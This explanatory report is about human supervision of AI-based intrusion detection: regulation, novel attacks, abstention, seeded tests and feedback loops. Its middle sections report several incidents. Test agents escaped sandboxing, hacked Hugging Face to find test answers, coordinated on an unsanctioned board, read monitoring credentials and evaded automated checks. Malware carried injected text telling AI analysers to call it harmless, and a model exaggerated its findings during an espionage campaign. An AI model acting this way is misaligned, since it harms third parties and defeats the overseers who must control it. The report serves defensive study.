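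The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of how they are used. The category closest to intrusion detection covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, therefore concludes that AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff is not high-risk. AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operation, to support decisions such as shutdowns, can be high-risk.

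The category is also limited to organisations officially designated as critical entities, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Its listed sectors do not include hospitals, so it would not cover a hospital's detector, even one that could shut down the records server.

A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treated AI security components in wireless devices as high-risk for this reason. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* has since changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. It is unclear whether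 security software in a connected device still qualifies.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 if their use makes them high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 if product law covers them. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

An ordinary company's detector will therefore probably not be subject to Article 14 on either date. This is less certain for a tool that can shut down the computers controlling a power grid, because the tool in the Commission's example only alerts staff and operates independently of those computers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

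Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for AI agents is closer to Ghanem's answer because it calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. A hospital that followed the framework would require approval before its software shut down the records server, but not necessarily before the software blocked a network address for an hour.

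## How novel attacks change the division of work

Ghanem's criteria and Singapore's guidance divide the work according to the action being taken, but the division should also depend on how familiar the attack is. A detector's score is least reliable when an attack resembles nothing in its rules or training data, which is a reason to involve a person. But software may need to act on its own, because attackers who use AI can try new approaches faster than analysts can review them.

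### Four kinds of novelty

An attack can be new to a detector in several ways, which affect signature detection and anomaly detection differently.

| What is new | Signature detection | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| **A software flaw, used in a familiar way** | Misses the entry but may catch later steps | May flag what the intruder does after entry |
| **The technique** | Usually misses it | Flags it if it changes something the detector measures |
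| **The malicious use of ordinary administrative tools** | Misses it, or flags all the legitimate use as well | May flag an unusual user, time or machine |
| **A disguise meant to mislead the detector** | Misses it if the disguise changes the details in the rule | Misses it if the activity stays close to normal |

New flaws matter because attackers often get in through software. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Tech Trenches' newsletter article *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. Not all of these flaws were new, since organisations took a median of 43 days to fix one. An attacker who enters through a new flaw must still find files, collect passwords and send data out, and rules exist for many of those steps. Dietz and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about an intrusion as a whole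 when they write that most detectors in use rely on signatures and so can't cope with intrusions nobody has seen before.

A new technique is harder to catch because the later steps of the attack may be unfamiliar too. An anomaly detector can help only if it measures something the technique changes. For example, a detector that uses flow records will miss a technique that leaves the size, timing and destination of connections unchanged.

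Intruders' use of administrative tools is hard to detect because IT staff use the same remote-control programs and scripts. A rule that flagged every use would mostly flag legitimate work. An anomaly model might flag a receptionist's account that ran such a tool at 03:00, but it might also flag a technician who was repairing the receptionist's computer overnight. An analyst can phone the technician and ask. People probably have their greatest advantage over detectors in these cases, because the data often doesn't contain the answer.

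Attackers can mislead a detector through evasion (changing their activity so it looks harmless) or poisoning (influencing the data the detector learns from). Poisoning can happen even if the attacker doesn't intend it, when a detector retrains on traffic from an intruder it missed.

Attackers can now try to mislead language models too. Tech Trenches describes a malware sample from June 2025 that contained text instructing any AI system examining it to report the file as harmless. The security company Check Point tried the sample on two models, and both ignored the instruction. The internet company Cloudflare later tested seven models on files with deceptive comments planted in them. A small amount of such text could change a model's verdict, but with more than a thousand comments, some models detected the malware almost as well as before, because the repetition was suspicious. An analyst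 who found such text in a file would probably treat it as evidence of an attack.

Even when a detector catches a novel attack, it usually leaves more work for people. An anomaly alert doesn't identify the attack, and Husák and colleagues point out that this also makes an automatic response harder to design.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators hardly used machine-learning detectors after many years of research. Husák and colleagues call the paper the first critical assessment of the field and found the situation largely unchanged 14 years later.

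Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble the examples it learned from than things that don't. A spam filter works well because it has learned from huge numbers of both unwanted and ordinary emails. An online shop can recommend books by finding customers with similar purchases. A novel attack has no similar examples, so finding one is the task that suits machine learning least.

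Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks, but it would work well only if the training data covered nearly all harmless behaviour. Network traffic varies enormously, even from one hour to the next, and organisations keep adding new programs, suppliers and staff.

Sommer and Paxson call the remaining difficulty a semantic gap. A detector can correctly report that a connection is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful, and that depends on what the organisation permits. A university might allow file-sharing that a bank would treat as an incident. Errors are also far more serious in intrusion detection than in book recommendation.

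They advised researchers to apply machine learning to a narrow task, such as finding one class of attack, and to understand why a detector works before trusting its results.

One good reply to the argument is that few attacks are new in every respect, so a detector may recognise a familiar part. Another is that Sommer and Paxson wrote about models trained on a limited set of network data, whereas a modern language model is trained on a vast amount of text about computers and attacks, and can look up facts about the organisation during an investigation. This broader knowledge weakens the claim that learning depends on similar examples, but it does not close the semantic gap. The language model that kept reporting nightly backups as theft had plenty of general knowledge but no information about the backups.

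### Detection rates on unfamiliar attacks

Researchers can simulate new attacks by leaving some types of attack out of the training data. In an evaluation for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000) gave six research groups seven weeks of simulated traffic for training and two weeks for testing. At ten false alerts a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of the attacks that also appeared in the training data, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, including some that gave outsiders full control of a machine.

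Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2023), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, held out one type of attack at a time and trained models on the others. The models recognised most of the held-out types but failed badly on a few. Those few had measurements furthest from those of the attacks in training, as Sommer and Paxson's argument would predict. A good average score on held-out attacks therefore does not guarantee that a model will detect an attack designed to be different.

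Another method is to train a model on older data and test it on newer data. This also measures drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as a network and its attackers change. Husák and colleagues describe how variants of an attack can become too different from the original for a model to recognise, and how harmless traffic can change until it resembles the attacks in the training data.

*AnoShift* (Drăgoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) tested models on ten years of traffic from Kyoto University, much of it from decoy machines set up to attract attackers. The researchers trained the models on traffic from 2006–2010 and measured how often a randomly chosen attack got a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen harmless connection. Guessing would score 50%. An isolation forest scored about 86% on held-back traffic from the same years, 75% on traffic from 2011–2013 and 27% on traffic from 2014–2015.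 In that last period, it usually rated the attack as more normal than the harmless connection. These figures show how far performance can fall as traffic changes, but not how fast it normally falls, because few companies would keep a model for that long without retraining it and traffic to decoy machines differs from a company's own.

The proportion of attacks that are novel can matter as much as the detector's quality. Suppose a detector catches 95% of known attacks and 30% of novel ones. Out of 1,000 attacks, it would catch:

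| Novel share | Known attacks caught | Novel attacks caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 855 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 885 (88.5%) |
| **40%** | 570 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 690 (69%) |

The number of missed attacks rises from 115 to 310, although the detector is the same. A company that tested it only on known attacks would measure 95% in both cases and would not notice the increase.

With one severe intrusion a year, costing $5 million if missed, the average annual loss from missed attacks would rise from $575,000 to $1.55 million. Better detection of known attacks would reduce this loss only slightly. When 40% of attacks are novel, raising the detection rate for known attacks from 95% to 99% catches 24 more of every 1,000 attacks, while raising the rate for novel attacks from 30% to 40% catches 40 more.

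Frequent retraining reduces drift but makes poisoning easier, because it gives recent traffic more influence on the model. It also takes time that operators may not have. Husák and colleagues warn that busy teams may retrain rarely or never, and so lose the benefit for which they installed the models.

### When a confident score means little

Many models give extreme scores to cases far from anything in their training data, so a company can't rely on uncertain scores to recognise novel attacks.

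Suppose a simple classifier uses only x, the number of gigabytes a computer sends at night. In training, harmless computers sent about 1 gigabyte and thefts involved about 10. The model might learn this formula:

> score = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − x))

A transfer of 1 gigabyte scores 1.8%, and one of 10 gigabytes scores 99.3%. A transfer of 40 gigabytes scores almost exactly 100%, although the training data contained nothing like it and it could be the first backup of a new server. A thief who sends 0.1 gigabytes a night scores 0.7%, lower than the typical harmless computer, but would have stolen 10 gigabytes after 100 nights.

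Chowdhury and Tanvir adjusted the scores to behave like real probabilities. This works for cases similar to those used for the adjustment, but it can't establish how likely an unfamiliar case is to be an attack, because no one has counted how such cases turned out.

A safer design lets the model abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case to a person. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) developed a version of this for malware classifiers in *Transcend*. The basic idea is to measure how strange a new case is, for instance by its distance from the nearest training examples, and to compare it with a reserve of ordinary cases that the model didn't train on:

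> p-value = (reserve cases at least as strange + 1) / (reserve cases + 1)

If four of 9,999 harmless reserve cases are at least as strange as a new case, the new case's p-value is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. A company that abstains when the p-value is below 0.1% would send this case to an analyst, unless it closely resembled a known attack.

Abstention is expensive because nearly all cases are harmless. If the system abstains on every case below a threshold of 0.1%, it will, by design, send analysts about 0.1% of ordinary harmless cases. The example firm scores 3.65 million cases a year, so its analysts would get about 3,650 extra cases a year, or ten a day. Reviewing them would cost $182,500 a year and double the analysts' work. A threshold of 1% would add 100 cases a day.

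Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common novel attacks are. Suppose the firm has one severe intrusion a year and its detector misses 70% of novel attacks. Abstention sends half of those missed attacks to analysts, who recognise 80% of the ones they see. If 40% of intrusions were novel, the firm would avoid an average of $560,000 in losses a year, three times what it spent. If only 10% were novel, it would avoid $140,000, less than it spent. The firm would break even with a novel share of about 13%, or 26% if analysts recognised only 40% of the attacks they saw. The lower recognition rate may be more realistic, because analysts have little to start from when told only that a case is strange.

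Abstention also fails when a novel attack looks ordinary. In *Are Existing Out-of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) point out that a picture of an unfamiliar animal usually looks different from a model's training pictures, but a new attack may closely resemble ordinary traffic. They tested six techniques for spotting unfamiliar input. These caught a substantial share of new malicious traffic, and simple combinations caught nearly all of it in their tests. The patient thief would probably still escape detection, because sending 0.1 gigabytes in a night is ordinary.

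### How defenders noticed AI-run intrusions

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people made only a few important decisions in each intrusion. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations.

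Anthropic, which ran the model, raised the alert, not the organisations under attack. It could see the attackers' requests to Claude, which no detector on a victim's network could. This kind of monitoring doesn't work against attackers who run a model on their own computers. It also helped defenders that Claude sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found, because the attackers had to check its results.

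By July 2026, AI systems were carrying out cyberattacks without a person directing them. The security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack (Fortune, 2026). In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack that AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Two investigators from METR, which tests AI systems independently, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in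 hacking incident* (2026).

These dates come from Tech Trenches, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees test agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
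| 9 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs of the escape in their own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the attack largely through AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its anomaly detection uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. But the system failed to alert the on-call team, according to Tech Trenches. The attackers spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

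Accounts of the response time differ. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, while Tech Trenches dates containment to 16 July, three days after the attack ended in Forlini's timeline. Even two days is far too slow for this kind of intruder. Much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. To recover, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to *SEC536*, a SANS training course.

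The investigation was faster than the response. The attacking agents had left about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which had failed. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would have needed more than 2,900 hours. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and identify which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and finished in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because it involved real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

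OpenAI's staff had a better chance to stop the attack than Hugging Face's did. On 27 June, 12 days before the attack began, they traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. They had a correct alert and a fairly accurate explanation, but decided to let the test continue. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The British Library and Target had also received correct alerts, but at OpenAI the novelty of the situation may have contributed to the decision, because staff who had never seen a test turn into an attack on another company had little reason to expect one.

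Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and initially found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Two of the three organisations had been unaware of the break-in, according to Tech Trenches.

These cases are unusual, and the attackers came from well-equipped AI companies or used their models. The security company Mandiant reported in 2026 that most intrusions still resulted from human and organisational failures, not directly from AI. Many of the methods used at Hugging Face were familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

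### People or software first

Novel attacks most clearly strengthen the case for human judgement when the evidence lies outside the detector's data, as with the technician's overnight repair. People may also be harder for attackers to anticipate. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. One explanation is that agents have more trouble predicting what a person will notice. A less reassuring explanation is that so few people were looking that the agents had little reason to hide from them.

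The June alert is evidence against relying on people, since they can also misread unfamiliar activity. The number of alerts is also a problem. If each of 700 agents had caused one alert and each alert had taken ten minutes to review, one analyst would have needed about 117 hours, or nearly 15 working days. Grouping related alerts would help, but someone would still have to recognise that they were related.

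An automated attacker needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, so it doesn't have to be better than a skilled person. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that took a human expert an estimated 14 to 20 hours, a full attempt by an AI cost about £65. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that models released before March 2026 usually set off obvious alerts, so a well-monitored organisation would probably catch them. That may not be true of newer models, and it depends on somebody responding to the alerts.

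Defenders can use the same models, but more computing power may help them less. *Beyond Success Rate*, a study cited by Tech Trenches, found that more computing power improved AI performance on attack tasks but not on security operations center (SOC) investigations, which depended more on choosing the right tools and searches. An attacker can also make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

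Letting a language model decide on containment has its own risks. The OpenSec tests, published in February 2026, gave four models simulated incidents in which the evidence included text meant to mislead them. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every incident, with a false positive rate of 82.5%, and acted before gathering evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of incidents, with a false positive rate of 45%. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless targets. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may be less quick to act, but a firm should test this before letting one disconnect its servers.

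### Containment triggered by harmful effects

Software can also respond to what an attack does without recognising the attack. Suppose an intruder encrypts 20 files a second on the example firm's file server. A fixed rule pauses any program that rewrites 200 files within ten seconds, so the firm loses access to about 200 files. If an analyst had to approve the pause and did so after 26 minutes, as in the earlier example, the intruder would have encrypted about 31,200 files. The rule works the same way whether the intruder used a new flaw, a stolen password or an administrator's own tools.

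Suppose such rules stopped 60% of the attacks that the detector in the earlier example missed. If the novel share rose from 10% to 40%, the proportion of attacks caught or stopped would fall from 95.4% to 87.6%. Without the rules, it would fall from 88.5% to 69%. The real benefit could be smaller if the rules tend to miss the same attacks as the detector.

Unusual effects, like unusual traffic, can be harmless. A software upgrade can rewrite thousands of files, and a new backup can send more data than a thief would. The automatic response should therefore be mild, easy to reverse, and within limits that a manager has set in advance. For example, the system could pause a program until an analyst can look at it.

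Decoys avoid most of this problem, although an intruder may never touch one. A firm can create an administrator account that nobody has any reason to use, and disconnect any computer that tries to log in with it. Even if 99% of attempts came from curious employees or security scanners, the other 1% would come from intruders, which is well above the 0.195% at which automatic isolation became the firm's cheapest choice.

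Some harm happens too quickly or too quietly for this approach. Restoring 200 encrypted files from a backup is easy, but nobody can retrieve a stolen file. A spy who reads a few documents a day has no effect large enough to trigger a rule. At Hugging Face, the agents asked the system only to simulate destructive commands, so a rule triggered by actual deletion would not have stopped them. Rules would have had to detect earlier effects, such as the theft of passwords or their use on unfamiliar machines. Elastic, which sells detection software, matched each stage of the intrusion to rules it already offered, but it did so after Hugging Face had published the stages, so this doesn't show that the rules would have caught the attack in time.

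The intruder must also be unable to switch off the rules. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert in June. A firm should therefore keep the controls for automatic containment on a separate system, with separate passwords.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has since changed its process so that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will stop automatically if the problem remains unresolved. This protects against a slow or absent reviewer, but it might not have stopped the test in June, because the staff who reviewed the alert then could have marked it as resolved.

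## How to find out whether supervision works

OpenAI's new process can show that someone answered an alert, but not that the answer was right. An organisation can't rely on real attacks to measure how often its analysts are right, because there are too few of them.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose severe attacks trigger alerts at a company once every five years on average. A good team of analysts recognises 80% of these attacks and a poor team 20%. In any one year, the good team has a 96% chance of avoiding a breach and the poor team an 85% chance. A manager who starts by thinking the team is equally likely to be good or poor should be only 53% confident that it is good after one year without a breach, and 77% confident after ten.

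This also assumes that the company notices its breaches. Equifax would have counted most of the 76 days of its attack as quiet.

### Auditing closed alerts

A second analyst can re-examine a random sample of the alerts that the first analysts closed. If none of them turns out to be a real attack, the rule of three gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of closed alerts that were real:

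> upper limit ≈ 3 / number of clean reviews

Showing that the share is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean reviews. The example firm gets about 3,650 alerts a year, so it would need roughly eight years even if it rechecked every closed alert. At $50 a review, the audit would cost $1.5 million.

Eight years of clean audits would also show only that the analysts catch more than about 59% of the attacks that raise an alert. The firm gets an average of 0.9 real alerts a year. If 1 in 10,000 closed alerts were real, the analysts would be missing 0.37 attacks a year, or about 41% of those that raise an alert. The 59% figure also depends on knowing how often attacks come, because if none came in those years, analysts who closed every alert unread would pass the audit.

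Auditing the most suspicious closed alerts first would be cheaper. If nearly all missed attacks were in the top tenth of alerts ranked by suspicion, reviewing about 3,000 alerts from that tenth and finding no attacks would support almost the same conclusion for $150,000. The example firm would still need eight years to collect those 3,000 alerts. A SOC with 4,500 alerts a day would have 30,000 within a week, but reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours.

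Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognised 80% of the attacks that the first analysts missed, the firm would need 37,500 clean reviews instead of 30,000. The real figure is probably higher, because an attack that one analyst missed is likely to be harder than average to recognise. Auditors should at least judge the alert before they see the first verdict.

Audits are more useful for finding poor reasoning than for finding missed attacks, because poor reasoning is much more common. In the field study by Moosmann and colleagues, most of the correct verdicts lacked a correct explanation. Three reviewers graded each explanation on whether it showed why the alert was true or false and whether another analyst could use it. They agreed on 82% of the grades before discussing the rest. A SOC could grade a few hundred closed alerts the same way and learn something from each, because an analyst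 can close a harmless alert for a bad reason.

An audit also needs reliable answers to compare the verdicts with. Moosmann and colleagues classify one case of routine Windows traffic as a false alert. But in a footnote they describe the same alert as true, and explain that the machine should never have produced this traffic.

### How a seeded test works

A seeded test is faster because the organisation creates the attack itself and knows the right answer. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, describe an open-source tool for such tests. They took the idea from LIGO, an observatory that looks for gravitational waves, where scientists inject artificial signals to check that they would detect real ones. A test has four steps:

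1. The test team designs an attack by joining recordings of network traffic from its successive stages, such as scanning, breaking in and contacting a command server. It changes the addresses to match the organisation's network and records the correct answer.
2. The team inserts the attack at a time the analysts don't know. It can play the recording into a live sensor or into a copy of the system that runs on recorded traffic.
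3. The team scores the analysts' report against the correct answer. Rosso and colleagues count an attack as found if the report names both the attacker's and the victim's address.
4. The team debriefs the analysts. It shows them the evidence they missed and works out whether the cause was a mistake, missing information or a detector that raised no alert.

In a live test, someone outside the shift should be ready to step in before anyone shuts down a working server because of a simulated attack.

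The test should also include harmless cases, because analysts who escalated everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *SIR-Bench* created realistic attacks by taking false alerts from real investigations and replaying attack actions in the same setting. A SOC could test whether its analysts can tell the original alert from the altered version.

Feeding a test attack into a sensor tests both the detector and the analysts, while placing a ready-made alert in the queue tests only the analysts. The team should record whether the detector or the analysts missed each attack, because better supervision can't catch an attack that raised no alert.

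### The SAIBERSOC experiment

To check whether seeded tests can detect a small change in a SOC, Rosso and colleagues ran an experiment with 124 master's students at a European technical university. The students worked in 63 groups, nearly all pairs, and used the systems of a real SOC with recorded traffic from the university. About half the groups had the default Suricata rules. For the others, the researchers reduced the number of active rules by 14% by switching off those that reported activities the university allowed, such as using chat software.

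Each group had 50 minutes to find two attacks. One imitated Mirai, a botnet, and triggered several high-priority alerts. The other used a flaw in a mail server and triggered only one.

| | Default rules | Fewer rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups** | 32 | 31 |
| **Found the botnet attack** | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| **Found the mail server attack** | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| **Reports submitted** | 73 | 89 |
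| **Reports about a seeded attack** | 19 | 29 |

The groups with fewer rules submitted significantly more reports and were significantly more likely to find the mail server attack, but the difference for the botnet attack could be due to chance. The paper describes them as three times more likely to find the mail server attack, but that figure compares odds, and the share of groups that found it only roughly doubled. This is good evidence that removing irrelevant alerts helps people, or at least students, notice a quiet attack.

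Some groups found an attack without fully understanding it. The scoring counted all 26 groups that found the mail server attack as successes. Of these, 22 identified how the attacker got in, but only five identified the scan that came first.

Most reports described neither of the two attacks, and the researchers had found no sign of others in the recorded traffic. The students knew that at least one attack was coming, could earn half a bonus point for identifying an attacker, and lost nothing for a false report. Analysts on an ordinary shift have much less reason to expect an attack.

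Ten newly hired analysts at a commercial SOC later judged alerts in a copy of their own system, including some from attacks injected with the same tool. Five had only the usual training and recognised 66% of the alerts worth escalating, while the other five followed a 13-step checklist and recognised 89%. Both groups correctly rejected 95% of the remaining alerts. This was closer to real work than the student experiment, but about one alert in nine came from an attack, and the analysts knew they were in an experiment.

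Evidence from live operations is still scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening from 2015 to 2026 and found that only a small share had evidence from working SOCs. A trial that seeded attacks into a live queue for a year or more would be particularly useful because it could show whether catch rates change over many ordinary shifts.

### What a test can resolve

If analysts catch a share p of n seeded attacks, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

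> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 attacks and 80% caught, the margin is 11 percentage points either way, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. At three tests a month, the rate suggested earlier for the example firm, precision improves slowly:

| Seeded attacks | Margin if 80% are caught | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 25 points | 3 months |
| **50** | 11 points | 17 months |
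| **250** | 5 points | 7 years |

The firm would learn more about its analysts from seventeen months of testing than from eight years of clean audits. But it could not tell from those tests whether a new tool had raised the catch rate from 80% to 85%. To be reasonably sure of a change between two sets of 50 tests, it would need a difference of about 16 percentage points.

Results for individual analysts are even less certain. If ten analysts shared the 50 tests equally, each would get five, and an analyst who caught four could have a true catch rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Managers should therefore not use these scores to decide promotions.

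Variations on one attack also give less evidence than separate attacks. The 794 cases in *SIR-Bench* come from 129 incident patterns, about six per pattern. An analyst who recognises one version may recognise the rest for the same reason, so the margin of error is wider than the formula gives for 794 independent cases.

### Whether seeding keeps analysts alert

Ghanem recommends seeded faults partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. In research by Parasuraman and Manzey, experts who had stopped properly checking reliable automation became vigilant again when its reliability varied. That research did not involve SOC analysts, so the benefit is plausible but unproven for them.

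Seeding simulated attacks could make analysts examine every alert more carefully, or it could lead them to assume that anything resembling an attack is a test. With three tests a month, the example firm's analysts would see 40 simulated attacks for every real one. The firm should therefore require the normal response until the test team confirms that an attack is simulated, and avoid reusing addresses or other details that would let analysts recognize a test.

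A firm can badly overestimate how many attacks its analysts catch if its tests resemble only known attacks. Suppose analysts catch 80% of familiar attacks and 40% of novel ones, and that 40% of real attacks are novel. They would catch 64% of real attacks, but a test with only familiar attacks would put the figure at about 80%. More tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but leave the estimate about 16 percentage points too high.

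A better test set would include misuse of ordinary administrative tools and attacks designed by people who have not seen the detector's rules. The firm should score familiar and unfamiliar attacks separately, since the mix in the test may differ from the mix in real life. Ghanem also advises keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly, because an attacker who learned their contents could design an attack they don't cover.

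### How analysts' verdicts train a detector

Analysts' verdicts can also become training data. In active learning, a model chooses the cases that would be most useful for a person to label, then learns from the answers. An early security system of this kind came from researchers at MIT and the company PatternEx in 2016. Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, in *AI 2*, describe a daily cycle:

1. The system calculates 24 measurements of each user's behaviour, such as the number of places from which the user logged in.
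2. Three anomaly detection methods rank the most unusual activity.
3. An analyst labels the top cases as normal or as a particular type of attack.
4. A supervised classifier learns from the labels, and helps the anomaly models choose the next day's cases.

The researchers tested the system on three months of logs from an online platform. In the twelfth week, with analysts reviewing 200 cases a day, its detection rate was 86.8%, compared with 7.9% for anomaly detection alone. The improvement averaged a factor of 3.4 over the 12 weeks.

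The false positive rate was 4.4%, which would be very high for a detector that examined every user. If that rate came from 200 cases a day, the test can have included only about 4,500 harmless users a day, although the platform had hundreds of thousands of users. The result shows that feedback helps a model rank cases, but it is weak evidence of how well the model performs when attacks are extremely rare.

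Active learning can also help analysts decide which alert to investigate next. In *Human-in-the-loop cyber intrusion detection using active learning*, Kim, Dán and Zhu treat an intruder's progress as a hidden state that software estimates from alerts. The software selects the alerts that should best distinguish an attack from harmless activity, and analysts investigate them. In simulations, this cut detection time by up to 79% compared with a fixed order of priorities, with the same average time between false detections. The model allows for mistakes by analysts. In *Boosting Cyber Resilience with Human-in-the-loop AI*, Dán's 2024 presentation of the same work, two experts with different expertise did better than two with the same expertise.

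### Learning when to defer to a person

A model that abstains passes on cases that look strange to it, whether or not a person could judge them better. In learning to defer, the system also estimates how well each person would do. It should pass an alert to an analyst if:

> expected cost of the model's mistakes > expected cost of the analyst's mistakes + cost of the review

This is similar to the earlier comparison between dismissal and review, but uses a separate reliability estimate for each analyst and type of alert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on how many cases each analyst can take. It applies the method to financial fraud, where one model raises alerts and a second system decides which alerts go to which expert.

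Suppose that one analyst misses 10% of malware attacks and 40% of password attacks, and that another does the reverse. If the system assigns alerts at random and the two types are equally common, the analysts will miss 25% of attacks. If each gets the type they are better at catching, they will miss 10%, with no extra work.

The example firm would need years of seeded tests to estimate each analyst's catch rate for each type of attack, and those rates may change in the meantime. Fraud teams can estimate such rates more easily because fraud is far more common than severe breaches. A small SOC would probably do better to assign alerts by training and experience, and use seeded tests to check the whole team's results.

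### How a detector learns people's mistakes

When attacks are rare, analysts' labels make poor training data. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts wrongly labeled about 10% of harmless cases as real. At that rate, the example firm's analysts would label about 365 harmless alerts a year as attacks, along with 0.7 real ones. A classifier trained on these labels would mostly learn what confuses analysts. Even with an error rate of 1%, wrong attack labels would outnumber right ones by about 50 to one. The firm should therefore train the classifier on the outcomes of full investigations rather than on analysts' first verdicts.

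Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that they count unreported attacks in their data as legitimate activity. When an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the model learns to treat the attack as harmless. It may then score the next similar attack so low that no analyst sees it, so nobody corrects the mistake.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct verdicts. At the university SOC described earlier, analysts often closed alerts about tunnelling software because they knew students used it. A model trained only on these verdicts might classify all tunnels as harmless, including one that an intruder opened from a payroll server. The mistake could spread if organisations share a model. According to the World Economic Forum's *A human-machine collaboration to defend against cyberattacks*, PatternEx used analysts' feedback to update its models for all its customers.

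A SOC can limit this damage by regularly sending analysts a random sample of low-scoring cases. It should also keep a set of confirmed attacks out of the training data and test each new version of the model on them before using it. Ghanem recommends that someone independent run these tests. If the SOC relabels seeded attacks as harmless after the debriefing, the detector may learn to ignore the real attacks they imitate.

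### Four measures of supervision

A SOC could track supervision with a few numbers, although each can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Catch rate on seeded attacks** | Seeded attacks recognised / seeded attacks shown to analysts | Analysts can raise it by escalating everything |
| **Time to intervene** | Time from the alert to effective containment | A good average can hide slow nights |
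| **Rate of justified overrides** | Correct overrides / all overrides | Analysts can raise it by correcting only obvious mistakes |
| **Share of closed alerts rechecked** | Closed alerts rechecked / all closed alerts | It ignores the quality of the checks |

Along with the catch rate, the SOC should report how many harmless cases were wrongly escalated. It should also report the median time to intervene and the time for the slowest tenth of cases. If the software acts by itself, the SOC should also run drills to measure how long a supervisor takes to stop it.

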